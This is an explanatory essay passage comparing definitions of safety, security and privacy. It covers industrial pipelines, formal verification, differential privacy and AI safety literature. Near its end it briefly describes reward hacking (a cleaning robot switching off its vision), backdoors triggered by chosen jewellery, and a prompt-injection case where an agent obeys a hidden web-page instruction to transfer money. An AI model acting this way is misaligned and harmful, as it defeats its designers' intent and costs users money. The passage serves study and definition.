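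The strongest objection to *anbao*, which Zhao accepts, is that laws, standards and the names of university subjects already use *anquan*. Zhao would keep *anquan* there and use *anbao* in new papers, textbooks and engineering documents, with the official term beside it where necessary. Another objection is that *anbao* sounds like a word for guards rather than computing. Zhao replies that "firewall" was a building term before it was used in computing. *Anfang*, a more familiar alternative, suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras, so it would not suit cryptography.

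The French experience suggests that a second word will help only if people agree on how safety and security differ. Zhao's paper distinguishes them in more than one way. Its abstract contrasts non-adversarial harm with adversarial threats, while a later section contrasts harm by the system with harm to it. Two Chinese engineers who both adopted *anbao* could therefore still disagree about whether protecting a system from lightning is safety or security, since lightning can harm the system but involves no adversary.

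### Are definitions only a matter of choice?

Some safety engineers hold that no definition is right or wrong, and that people choose one. This is largely true, since no experiment could show that the lightning strike was really a safety problem. Leveson's definition of safety does not limit the causes of a loss, so a broad reading of it includes sabotage and most of security. NIST's definition of security likewise includes most of safety, and neither definition is factually mistaken.

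But a definition can still suit its purpose poorly. If a company has one team for accidents to people and another for attacks on data, neither is responsible for the published backup or the sabotaged robot. Managers can find this gap before an incident occurs by testing the definitions on cases. Zhao makes a related point using Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's work on classification systems. Once an organisation builds categories into its forms and databases, they influence what its staff record and overlook. A hospital whose incident form offers only "equipment fault" and "cyberattack" will have no good record of how often nurses silence alarms to save time.

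## How do safety, security and privacy help or hinder one another in one system?

Even if a company divides the work clearly between a safety team and a security team, both teams change the same equipment. A lock or a software update that one team adds can help the other team, get in its way or make no difference to it. Piètre-Cambacédès sorted these effects into four relations, and Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, used the same four:

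- conditional dependency, where one property can hold only if the other does
- mutual reinforcement, where a measure for one also helps the other
- antagonism, where the requirements or measures conflict
- independence, where neither affects the other.

### The relations on a pipeline

Kriaa (2016) studied a hypothetical pipeline that carries a polluting liquid. Each pump and valve has a small computer, called a remote unit, which reads nearby sensors and exchanges messages with a control centre. A large pressure difference between neighbouring units usually means that the pipe has broken, so the control centre orders every unit to stop its pump or close its valve.

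An attacker who jams the link to the control centre can keep that order from arriving, so the pipeline's safety depends on its security. Security can also depend on safety, because in the crisis after an accident, safety alarms may take priority on the operators' screens and hide the signs of an intruder.

Kriaa's remote units can also shut down their own equipment without waiting for the control centre. This "reflex action" is designed for accidental breaks, but it also reinforces security because an attacker has to disable it as well. In Kriaa's model, removing it made a spill slightly more likely. The authentication code described earlier also reinforces safety, because it can detect accidental corruption as the checksum does.

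But the reflex action also gives an attacker a new way to break the pipe. By sending false pressure readings, the attacker can make a pump run hard and then cause the unit at the next valve to falsely detect a break. The unit shuts the valve suddenly, and the shock breaks the pipe.

In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States destroyed a generator by cyberattack. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, explains that they attacked through a safety device, a set of relays meant to stop the generator from connecting to the grid while out of step with it. Connecting it at the wrong moment puts enormous stress on the machine, like shifting a car into reverse on a motorway. Six years later, only two relay suppliers sold a device that prevented the attack.

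In an example of independence, the pipeline's owner installs a second, identical remote unit beside each existing one. The spare takes over if the first breaks down, but it has the same vulnerabilities, so it doesn't improve security. Kriaa thinks such cases are worth identifying because people too easily assume that a safety assessment has already dealt with a security risk.

### Doors and patches

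The standard example of antagonism is an exit door in a building with restricted access. It must be unlocked in a fire so that people can get out, but locked to keep intruders out.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) describes this door in Event-B, a language for building logical models step by step. The door must be open during a fire and closed during a burglary. Both requirements can hold only if a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, an unrealistic assumption.

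But in that model the door is either open or closed. Many real emergency exits have a bar that opens the door from the inside while the outside stays locked, which removes most of the conflict. Another common solution is a lock that releases when the fire alarm sounds, but it is weaker because an intruder can set off the alarm.

Kriaa repeats a story about a luxury car that thieves stole unusually often. Its designers had made the doors unlock in a rollover, which the car detected from weight on its roof. A thief could therefore unlock the car by jumping on the roof.

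Repairing a vulnerability can also make a system less safe. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, added such a case to a simplified version of the pipeline. An attacker has jammed the link between the control centre and one remote unit, but the reflex action still protects the pipeline. Engineers then patch a vulnerability in the link between two remote units. The patch accidentally blocks that link, so the unit at the pump can no longer signal the unit at the valve to close it.

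Li and Hankin calculate a safety score for each situation by subtracting the number of unsafe conditions from the number of safety conditions it meets, and they score security the same way. The patch lowers the safety score from 1 to 0 and raises the security score from −3 to −2. The scores show the conflict but can't resolve it, because every condition has the same weight, so losing the last protection against a spill counts only as much as repairing one of three weak links.

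The engineers could test the patch before installing it, but that takes time. Johnson notes that the owner of a safety-related system may have to recertify it after a significant change, so a repair can take years, during which attackers can exploit the vulnerability.

### A combined attack and fault tree

Safety engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as a spill, and works down through its possible causes. Under an AND gate all the causes must occur, while under an OR gate one is enough. In the 1990s, security specialists adapted fault trees into attack trees, which end in the steps an attacker takes.

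Here is a small combined tree for a pipeline, with invented numbers. An OR gate at the top joins two branches:

- **Accident (AND):** the pipe breaks by chance 0.1 times a year, and the shutdown system fails with a probability of 0.001.
- **Attack (AND):** someone attacks *a* times a year, disables the shutdown system with a probability of 0.5, and then breaks the pipe with a probability of 0.2.

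spills a year = (0.1 × 0.001) + (*a* × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.0001 + 0.1*a*

The owner can estimate the accidental branch from records of broken pipes and tests of the shutdown system. Nobody can measure *a*, for the reasons Ladkin gave. The last column shows how much the owner would gain by making the shutdown system ten times as reliable against accidents.

| Frequency of attacks | Average time between spills | Share of spills due to attacks | Fewer spills with a better shutdown system |
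|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 99 years | 99% | 1% |
| Once in 100 years | 909 years | 91% | 8% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 5,000 years | 50% | 45% |
| Once in 10,000 years | 9,091 years | 9% | 82% |
| Never | 10,000 years | 0% | 90% |

The pipeline's estimated spill rate is once a century or once in 10,000 years, depending on a guess about how often attacks happen. Whether the better shutdown system is worth buying also depends on that guess. The tree is still useful because it shows that attacks cause more spills than accidents if attacks happen more often than once in 1,000 years. An owner who is confident that attacks are that frequent can start with security without knowing the exact rate, but still can't promise a regulator any particular number of spills.

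Kolb and colleagues also point out that an OR gate usually works differently in an attack tree than in a fault tree. Suppose there are two ways to disable the shutdown system, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. In a fault tree, either may happen by chance, so the combined probability is 0.3 + 0.2 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.44. In an attack tree, the usual assumption is that the attacker picks the better way, which gives 0.3. A team that merges the two kinds of tree has to decide which rule applies at each OR gate.

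Kriaa's pipeline study used a more elaborate tree, a Boolean logic Driven Markov Process (BDMP), in which the lowest items can change state over time. Kriaa assumed one attack every three years and calculated a 6.18% chance of a spill within a year. The most likely attack had a probability of 4.53%, and the most likely accident 0.0019%.

These results depend on the assumed rate of attacks and on Kriaa's estimates of how often each step of an attack would succeed. They also depend on the model's allowing for repair of accidental failures but not for defence against attackers. The ranking is more robust than the total, since attacks would have to be over 2,000 times rarer before the most likely accident became more likely than the most likely attack.

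The joint model also revealed a scenario that separate analyses could miss. An attacker disables the shutdown system, fails to break the pipe and gives up. Nobody notices, and later the pipe breaks by accident. Kriaa put the probability at 0.073%, about 39 times that of the most likely pure accident. An earlier paper on the pipeline, *Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism*, also applied the method to a simple conflict between safety and security requirements, to help engineers choose between them.

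### What the models can express

Kolb and colleagues reviewed 14 formalisms, or systems of notation, for analysing safety and security together. Half of them combine fault trees with attack trees. Only five of the 14 can express all four relations.

| Formalism | How it can represent the conflict over the door | Calculates probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-fault trees | Two events that exclude each other, "locked" and "unlocked" | Yes |
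| BDMPs | A door that is in only one state at a time | Yes |
| Bayesian networks | A locked door raises one probability and lowers another | Yes |
| Alloy | Logical requirements that contradict each other | No |
| Event-B | Logical requirements that contradict each other | No |

Ordinary trees cannot easily represent antagonism because they have only AND and OR gates. With those gates, an extra fault can never make the top event less likely. But a locked door makes death in a fire more likely and burglary less likely, so the tree needs a way to represent "not locked".

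Some of the simpler methods for combining fault trees and attack trees attach attack trees to the bottom of a fault tree, so they can show an attack causing an accident but not an accident helping an attacker. Most tree methods also have a single top event, so they don't distinguish a safety loss from a security loss once it has occurred. Kolb and colleagues suggest giving each kind of loss its own top event.

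None of the 14 formalisms introduced a new element for the interaction between safety and security, or a new way to measure it. Kolb and colleagues also found no large case studies of the two together, although engineers have carried out many large studies of each separately. The biggest tree in their comparison had 24 gates, so it is unclear whether these methods would remain usable on a whole refinery.

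### Ways of joining the disciplines

Bhosale (2026) reports that risk management methods for industrial control systems still treat safety and security separately and rely on manual assessment. Researchers have proposed several ways to treat safety and security together.

The most ambitious approach is a unified method, in which one team merges all the requirements into a single set. This avoids duplicate work, and engineers can often keep their existing tools. Li and Hankin report Eames and Moffett's 1999 objection that a unified method can be so abstract that it hides conflicts. If the merged list says only that the exit door must "protect the occupants", readers won't see that the fire officer and the guard want different things.

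Johnson prefers to keep the disciplines separate but have them exchange information. In Johnson's Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the safety and security teams first agree on shared goals, a dictionary of terms and when to exchange results. Each team then does its own analysis. At the agreed times, the teams link their findings, for example by connecting a security threat to a related safety hazard, and they update the links when something changes.

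Johnson tried part of this method on published guidance for infusion pumps and found interactions that the guidance had not listed. One began with a low battery, which the safety analysis rated as a moderate hazard. Engineers might therefore have built the battery system to a lower standard, and an attacker could use that weakness to disrupt many connected pumps at once.

The framework requires extra meetings and documents, and it still needs people who understand both fields. Johnson also warns that careless use could create a false sense of security, and that the teams cannot link a vulnerability nobody has discovered. The trials so far have been small. They show that the method can find new interactions, but not how many it misses.

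A third approach, security-informed safety, starts from the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and colleagues examined how security affects such arguments. For example, if the pipeline's safety case claims that the remote units will close the valves, it also needs evidence that no intruder can change the units' software. The approach suits industries where regulators already require a safety case. But it covers security only where an attack could cause an accident, so it would leave out the theft of the company's customer records.

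William Young and Nancy Leveson extended STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, to include security. In their version, STPA-Sec, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They consider attackers only in the last step, when they look for both deliberate and accidental causes of each unsafe command. On the pipeline, one unsafe command is to close a valve suddenly while the pump is running hard. A broken sensor or a false message could cause it, and limiting how fast the valve can close would help against both. Like Winstead and colleagues, Young and Leveson argue that owners can control their system but not its attackers.

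Kolb and colleagues note that the STPA-based methods still depend on manual work by experts. Experts may find conflicts between safety and security during the analysis, but its diagrams are not designed to record them. Considering attackers last also has a drawback, because a valve limit that works against one false message may not stop an intruder who can also change the limit. The owner still needs a threat model before relying on the limit.

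### Adding privacy

The four relations also fit privacy. Patients' privacy depends on security, because an intruder who can read the dosing records can expose them. Collecting less data reinforces security by leaving less to steal. Encrypting the records, however, has no effect on whether the hospital sells them to an insurer.

Logs often put safety and security in conflict with privacy. Suppose an infusion pump's dose changes and the patient becomes ill. A log of the time, the old and new doses and the account that made the change can help investigators tell a typing mistake from an intrusion. The same log also shows which drugs the patient received, when each nurse was working and how often each one made a mistake. A manager could use it to judge the nurses' performance, although the hospital kept it to investigate incidents.

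The hospital could delete the log after 30 days. This would often be long enough to investigate an accident, because people usually notice accidents at once. But Menon and Vidalis point out that a security breach can continue undetected. If an intruder entered the network in January and the hospital found out in June, the record of how the intruder got in would be gone. Replacing names with codes, and storing the key to the codes separately, lets the hospital keep the log for longer at less risk to the nurses and patients. Some risk remains, since a shift rota may be enough to work out who a code refers to.

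Encryption keeps data secret, but it can also hide faults and attacks. If a pump sends its readings unencrypted, a technician can capture the network traffic and see that the pump is reporting 925 instead of 125. With encryption, the technician sees only scrambled data, and so does a monitoring device that searches the traffic for attacks. Engineers can record the readings inside the pump before encryption or give the monitoring device a key, but either solution creates another place from which an intruder could steal the data.

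Access controls can also put privacy in conflict with safety. Kolb and colleagues mention that passwords protect patients' medical data but hinder staff in an emergency. Some hospitals therefore let doctors override the restrictions and review each override afterwards. The review protects patients' privacy only if the system logs who opened the record.

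## Can the three be defined mathematically?

The hospital's rule that the system must log every emergency override is precise enough for engineers to prove that the software follows it. A proof covers every possible run of the software, while testers can try only some. Computer scientists have defined one kind of safety, one kind of security and one kind of privacy this precisely. Each definition covers less than engineers usually mean by the word, and a "safety" property in the mathematical sense need not involve danger.

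### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two types of requirement on programs. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, and a liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually does. According to *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), Lamport took both names from the theory of Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that run at the same time.

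The formal definitions treat each run of a program as a trace, an infinite sequence of states. (If the program stops, its last state repeats forever.) A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if all its traces belong to the set.

Consider a junction with a north–south light and an east–west light. One trace might begin:

(red, red), (green, red), (red, red), (red, green), …

The property "never both green" contains every trace without the state (green, green). If that state appears at step 50, the first 50 states prove the violation, and no later state can undo it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines *P* as a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a trace in *P*.

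"The east–west light eventually turns green" is a liveness property. However long the light has been red, it could still turn green, so no finite beginning proves a violation. If the light must turn green within two minutes, the requirement becomes a safety property, because two minutes of red prove a violation.

A controller that keeps both lights red forever satisfies the rule "never both green". Lamport notes in *Liveness* that programs that must not use a shared resource simultaneously also satisfy their rule trivially if none of them ever uses it.

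Engineers prove safety and liveness properties in different ways. For safety, suppose the controller changes one light at a time, and turns a light green only when the other is red. If the lights are not both green before a step, they cannot both be green after it. Both lights start red, so they are never both green. For liveness, engineers look for a quantity that must reach zero, such as a timer that counts down from 60 and gives the east–west light its turn at zero.

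Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. Suppose the lights must never be green at the same time, and the east–west light must eventually turn green. The safety part excludes traces in which both lights are green at some moment. The liveness part excludes traces in which the east–west light never turns green, a failure that can't be traced to any single moment.

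Neither definition mentions harm. Alpern and Schneider require only that the "bad thing" happen at an identifiable point, and one of their examples is serving requests out of order. "Amber never lasts more than five seconds" is as much a safety property as "never both green". The controller could satisfy both properties, and a driver could still run a red light and kill someone. The proof also assumes that the lamps show the colours the controller orders, but faulty wiring could prevent this.

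### Noninterference

Some security policies fit the same scheme. Access control is a safety property, because an operation performed without the necessary rights violates the policy as soon as it happens. A guarantee that every request eventually gets a response is a liveness property. But many secrecy policies are neither, because a single run is not enough to tell whether the system violates them.

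The standard definition of secrecy in this sense comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if its commands have no effect on what the other group sees. Let *w* be the full sequence of commands, *G* the group with secrets and *u* an outsider. For every *w*:

what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w* with all of *G*'s commands removed

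Suppose an addiction clinic keeps its bookings secret, but its public website shows which appointments are available.

| | Receptionist's secret command | Visitor's request | Visitor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | None | Is 10:00 available? | Available |
| Run B | Book a patient at 10:00 | Is 10:00 available? | Unavailable |

Run A is run B without the receptionist's command. The visitor sees different answers in the two runs, so the website leaks information about the booking. Run B alone is not enough to show the leak, because a clinic that never opened at 10:00 would show the same answer and leak nothing.

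Clarkson and Schneider therefore introduced hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by the set of all its possible runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system can produce.

This difference affects how programmers can safely change a verified design. They often start with a design that allows several behaviours and then remove some. Removing behaviours cannot violate a trace property, since every remaining run was already acceptable, but it can violate secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. An observer who sees a 1 cannot tell whether the program output the constant 1 or the secret bit. If a programmer narrows the design so that the program always outputs the secret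 bit, the observer learns the secret every time, even though the original design allowed each of these runs.

For some secrecy policies, two finite runs are enough to prove a violation. Engineers can then analyse two copies of the program side by side, with the same public inputs but different secrets, and prove that their public outputs never differ, which is an ordinary safety property of the pair.

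Hyperproperties also occur outside security. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) gives the example of an encoder that must never produce the same code for two different inputs. If an infusion pump's drug library gave two drugs the same code, a nurse might give the wrong one.

A limit on the average response time over all runs is another hyperproperty, because one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Safety as tolerable risk is much the same, because one burst tank does not prove that such tanks burst more often than once in 10,000 years. So safety as most safety standards define it is not a safety property in Lamport's sense.

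Noninterference is too strict for many useful systems. A login page that rejects a wrong password reveals something about the correct one. The clinic could stop its leak by hiding availability altogether, but then patients couldn't book online. Goguen and Meseguer left out user authentication, fault tolerance and what people can infer from information they are allowed to see. They described four stages of work, of which only the last is purely mathematical: finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, modelling the system and proving that the model satisfies the statement.

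### Differential privacy

People can use published statistics to infer information about individuals. Suppose a hospital announces that 12 of its nurses have silenced an alarm to save time, then announces 13 after one more nurse joins the survey. Readers can work out that the new nurse has silenced an alarm. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined in 2006, limits such inferences by adding randomness to the published result.

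Let *M* be a randomised procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of data that differ in one person's record. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A small ε (epsilon) means that one person's record can change the probability of any result only slightly. At ε = 0 the record has no effect, much as under noninterference, but then the results contain no information about anyone and are useless as statistics. A larger ε allows more accurate statistics but gives less privacy.

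Randomised response, a survey technique that goes back to the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, is a simple example. Each nurse secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the nurse tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. The probabilities of "yes" are:

if the true answer is yes: 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

if the true answer is no: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

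A nurse who has silenced an alarm is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one who has not. The probabilities are reversed for "no", so the ratio is again 3. Therefore e^ε = 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

A manager who thought there was a 10% chance that a particular nurse had silenced an alarm should raise that to 25% after hearing "yes". The nurse can still plausibly deny it. For the whole group, if *p* is the true share who have silenced an alarm, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 400 of 1,000 nurses answer "yes", the hospital can estimate *p*:

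*p* = 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3

The coin tosses would typically shift this estimate by two or three percentage points. But if the hospital repeats the survey every month with new tosses, the ratios multiply. After a year the limit on the ratio is 3¹², or 531,441, which gives almost no protection.

No theorem determines which ε is acceptable, so somebody has to choose it, as with tolerable risk. The definition also doesn't restrict what people do with the results. If the hospital learned that about 30% of nurses silence alarms, it could cut every nurse's bonus, including those of nurses who refused to take part in the survey. This would not violate differential privacy, because no individual's answer made much difference to the estimate. It could still be improper under contextual integrity if the nurses answered on the understanding that the survey was meant to protect patients.

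### Memory safety

A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory that it has set aside for the purpose. Suppose an infusion pump's software reserves 8 bytes for a patient's name but copies in 12. The extra 4 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next, which might be the dose limit. The error happens at an identifiable step and later steps cannot undo it, so memory safety is a safety property in Lamport's sense.

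In practice, violations of memory safety are mostly a security problem. An accidental overflow may crash the program or corrupt a value, but an attacker can choose the extra bytes so that the program follows their instructions. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that hackers can use this kind of overflow to break in. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year involved memory safety.

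A memory error in the pump's software could also kill a patient without any attacker. But memory safety would not prevent an overdose caused by a wrong formula, because software can calculate the wrong dose while accessing only the memory it is allowed to use.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proving that a program is memory-safe used to take years of expert effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

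The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on many generated inputs. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs about the compiled code. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified them, as the news site RBC-Ukraine reported. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which ordinary tests would be unlikely to cover.

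EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine give the conditions under which the guarantees hold.

| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 test entry points | Code that those tests cannot reach |
| Behaviour | Crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions (checks written into the code) | Wrong results, or secrets leaked without a memory error |
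| Input | Under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Program | Single-threaded and statically linked, with its libraries built into one file | Multi-threaded or dynamically linked programs |
| Machine | A model of a RISC-V processor running Linux | Other processors, and any difference between the model and a real machine |

An image decoder could therefore have the proven properties and still turn every picture upside down. Within their scope, though, the proofs are much stronger evidence than testing, because they cover every permitted input, including any an attacker might choose.

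People don't have to trust Claude to trust the proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it, and expected the difficulty to move to choosing the right specification.

Anthropic's later work on logic bugs supports that expectation. In these bugs, a program breaks a rule that its programmers may never have written down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known examples. When Claude Mythos 5 had only the source code, it found 8 bugs by attempting informal proofs of correctness and 11 by reviewing the code. When researchers also supplied the rule that each bug broke, it found all 21 by attempting proofs and 20 by reviewing the code. The totals may be too high because some newer models could recall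 many of the older bugs without seeing the code, but the same model did far better when given the rules.

### Guarantees for AI systems

A specification is even harder to write for an AI system that recognises images, since nobody has a formal definition of what a stop sign looks like. Researchers in certified robustness prove a narrower property, that small changes to a particular image will not change the system's answer.

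In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved such a guarantee for a method called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to the image many times and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, produces "stop sign", the answer cannot change while the total change to the image is smaller than:

*r* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

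Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A share of 84% corresponds to about one, so noise of 0.5 gives *r* ≈ 0.5. If each pixel value runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change 10,000 values by almost 0.005 each without affecting the answer. A sticker on the sign would change the image far more, so the guarantee would not cover it. Engineers estimate *p* from a sample, so there is also a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

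Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a similar guarantee from differential privacy. They treated the pixels of an image like the people in a database, which let them use a definition of privacy to protect against attack.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, "safe" has at least two mathematical meanings. Constrained reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit:

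maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ *d*

Suppose the cost is the number of times a warehouse robot hits someone, and *d* is 0.1 an hour. A robot that hits nobody for 99 hours and then hits ten people in the next hour meets the limit exactly. Limiting the average in this way resembles tolerable risk. Other researchers use a shield, a separate program that blocks any action that would break a fixed rule, such as entering an area where people work. That rule is a safety property in Lamport's sense, so a single violation breaks it.

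Engineers can also prove facts about an AI service without specifying good behaviour. Anthropic and its collaborators built FlashProve to produce a cryptographic proof that a specific language model generated a given reply, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A customer could use it to detect a provider that had secretly substituted a cheaper model. The proof protects the integrity of the service, but the reply could still be false or dangerous. The developers do not promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

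The most ambitious proposals aim to prove that an AI system will not cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of harm.

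Critics object that nobody can model people and their surroundings accurately enough, or specify every harm that matters. Supporters reply that the model can include uncertainty, and that engineers can begin with narrow tasks. Anthropic's results weaken the separate objection that such proofs take too much work to write, but they do less to answer the critics' objections about models and harms. RISC-V processors have a published definition of what each instruction does, but no comparable definition exists for patients. Engineers could prove that a pump's software never orders more than 10 millilitres an hour. To prove that the pump never kills anyone, they would also need a model of how each patient reacts to the drug and of what the nurse puts in the bag.

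## What do AI researchers and governments mean by AI safety and AI security?

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want engineers to prove that AI systems will cause no harm, say the AI safety problem is that very advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025, *What Is AI Safety?*). Other researchers use "AI safety" for work on chatbots that invent drug doses, hiring software that rejects older applicants, or criminals who write scam letters with AI. Some of them also include protecting AI systems from attack, while others treat that separately as AI security.

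### How the meaning of "AI safety" grew

According to Lin and colleagues, discussions of AI safety from the mid-2000s onward were mostly about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Researchers worried that such a system might pursue goals that conflicted with human interests, so they studied alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Like ordinary safety engineers, they wanted to stop a system from harming its environment, although their system did not yet exist and its environment was all of humanity.

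In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focused on existing machine learning because they thought that discussing extreme scenarios could lead to unnecessary speculation. Machine learning software learns from data instead of following programmers' rules. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from poor design, and used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

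| Problem | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot's objective ignores everything except the task | It knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The robot can meet the objective without doing the job | It switches off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot afford to check every decision | It throws away a phone along with sweet wrappers |
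| Safe exploration | The robot learns by trying things, some of them dangerous | It puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The robot works somewhere unlike the place where it trained | It uses office cleaning methods on a factory floor |

In these examples, no part of the robot has broken and nobody has attacked it. Under IEC 61508, most of them would be systematic failures, because they come from mistakes in specification or design. The robot that switches off its vision is like an infusion pump that follows a faulty specification exactly.

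Amodei and colleagues treated security as a related subject, along with privacy, fairness, transparency and abuse. A footnote distinguishes security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face recognition system creates a security problem because the AI system is the target, while one who trains an AI system to break into websites is abusing AI because the system is the weapon. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) similarly distinguished its own subject, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, from that of the AI safety literature, which dealt with unintended harm.

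Whether something is an accident in the 2016 sense depends on what the designer wanted. If an employer builds software to reject older applicants and it does so, the harm to those applicants is not an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases to find difficulties that the original categories do not adequately address.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, moved attacks inside safety. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. The new paper has four research areas:

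- robustness, which means withstanding both unusual events and adversaries
- monitoring, which includes detecting malicious use and hidden functions
- alignment
- systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

One of the hidden functions is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only in circumstances that an attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker could train a face recognition system to open a door for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. This would be a security problem under the 2016 footnote, but in 2021 it counted as a safety problem.

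Hendrycks and colleagues expected some methods to help with both accidents and attacks. A system that can withstand attacks may also cope better with rare accidents, and a detector for unusual inputs can warn of both hazards and new kinds of misuse. This overlap is a good reason for the two groups of researchers to work together. But a method that works against accidents can fail against an attacker, as the checksum on the pump's dose messages did.

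Their definition is also broad because it covers research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. Without that emphasis, work on a more accurate translation program would qualify. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also describes the 2021 scope as wider than that of 2016, because it includes monitoring and effects on the wider setting in which people use AI.

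### Current definitions compared

Recent definitions still differ. Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms for companies that use AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), by Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. For the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Bengio led 96 experts in reviewing the evidence. Governments agreed to support the review after a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

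| Source | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions | Resisting intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations |
| Chang and colleagues | Helping AI behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values | Keeping AI accountable, and protecting it from unauthorised use and from attacks on availability and integrity |
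| Ghosh and colleagues | Preventing or reducing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, whether accidental or adversarial | Protecting a system and its assets from adversaries |
| Bengio | Avoiding harmful outputs, including malicious use and costly malfunctions | Resisting technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code |

Cisco's definition of safety describes good conduct and doesn't mention harm, so under it an AI system that treats people unfairly is unsafe even if nobody suffers any injury or loss. Cisco's definition of security is unusual because it includes accountability. Chang and colleagues argue that people who let agents use their permissions must be able to inspect and control what the agents do. They want agents' actions to be transparent, and their definition of safety also includes transparency, so a log of an agent's decisions would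 serve both security and safety.

Ghosh and colleagues use safety as the umbrella term because a security failure in an agent can quickly harm its user. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to transfer money, and follows the instruction. This attack, which security specialists call prompt injection, is a security failure, and the lost money is a safety harm.

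But they do not use the words consistently. Earlier in the paper, they give "safety" a narrower meaning, concerning undesirable behaviour such as bias or invented facts, and promise to keep to it. After the umbrella definition, they say they will use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. They also published records of 10,796 test runs of an agent, divided into a security set and a safety set. The safety set is about harmful content, but both sets contain attacks, so they aren't divided by intent.

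Testing the definitions on four cases shows where they conflict. The table also includes the 2016 paper.

| Case | Amodei and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a drug dose | Accident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
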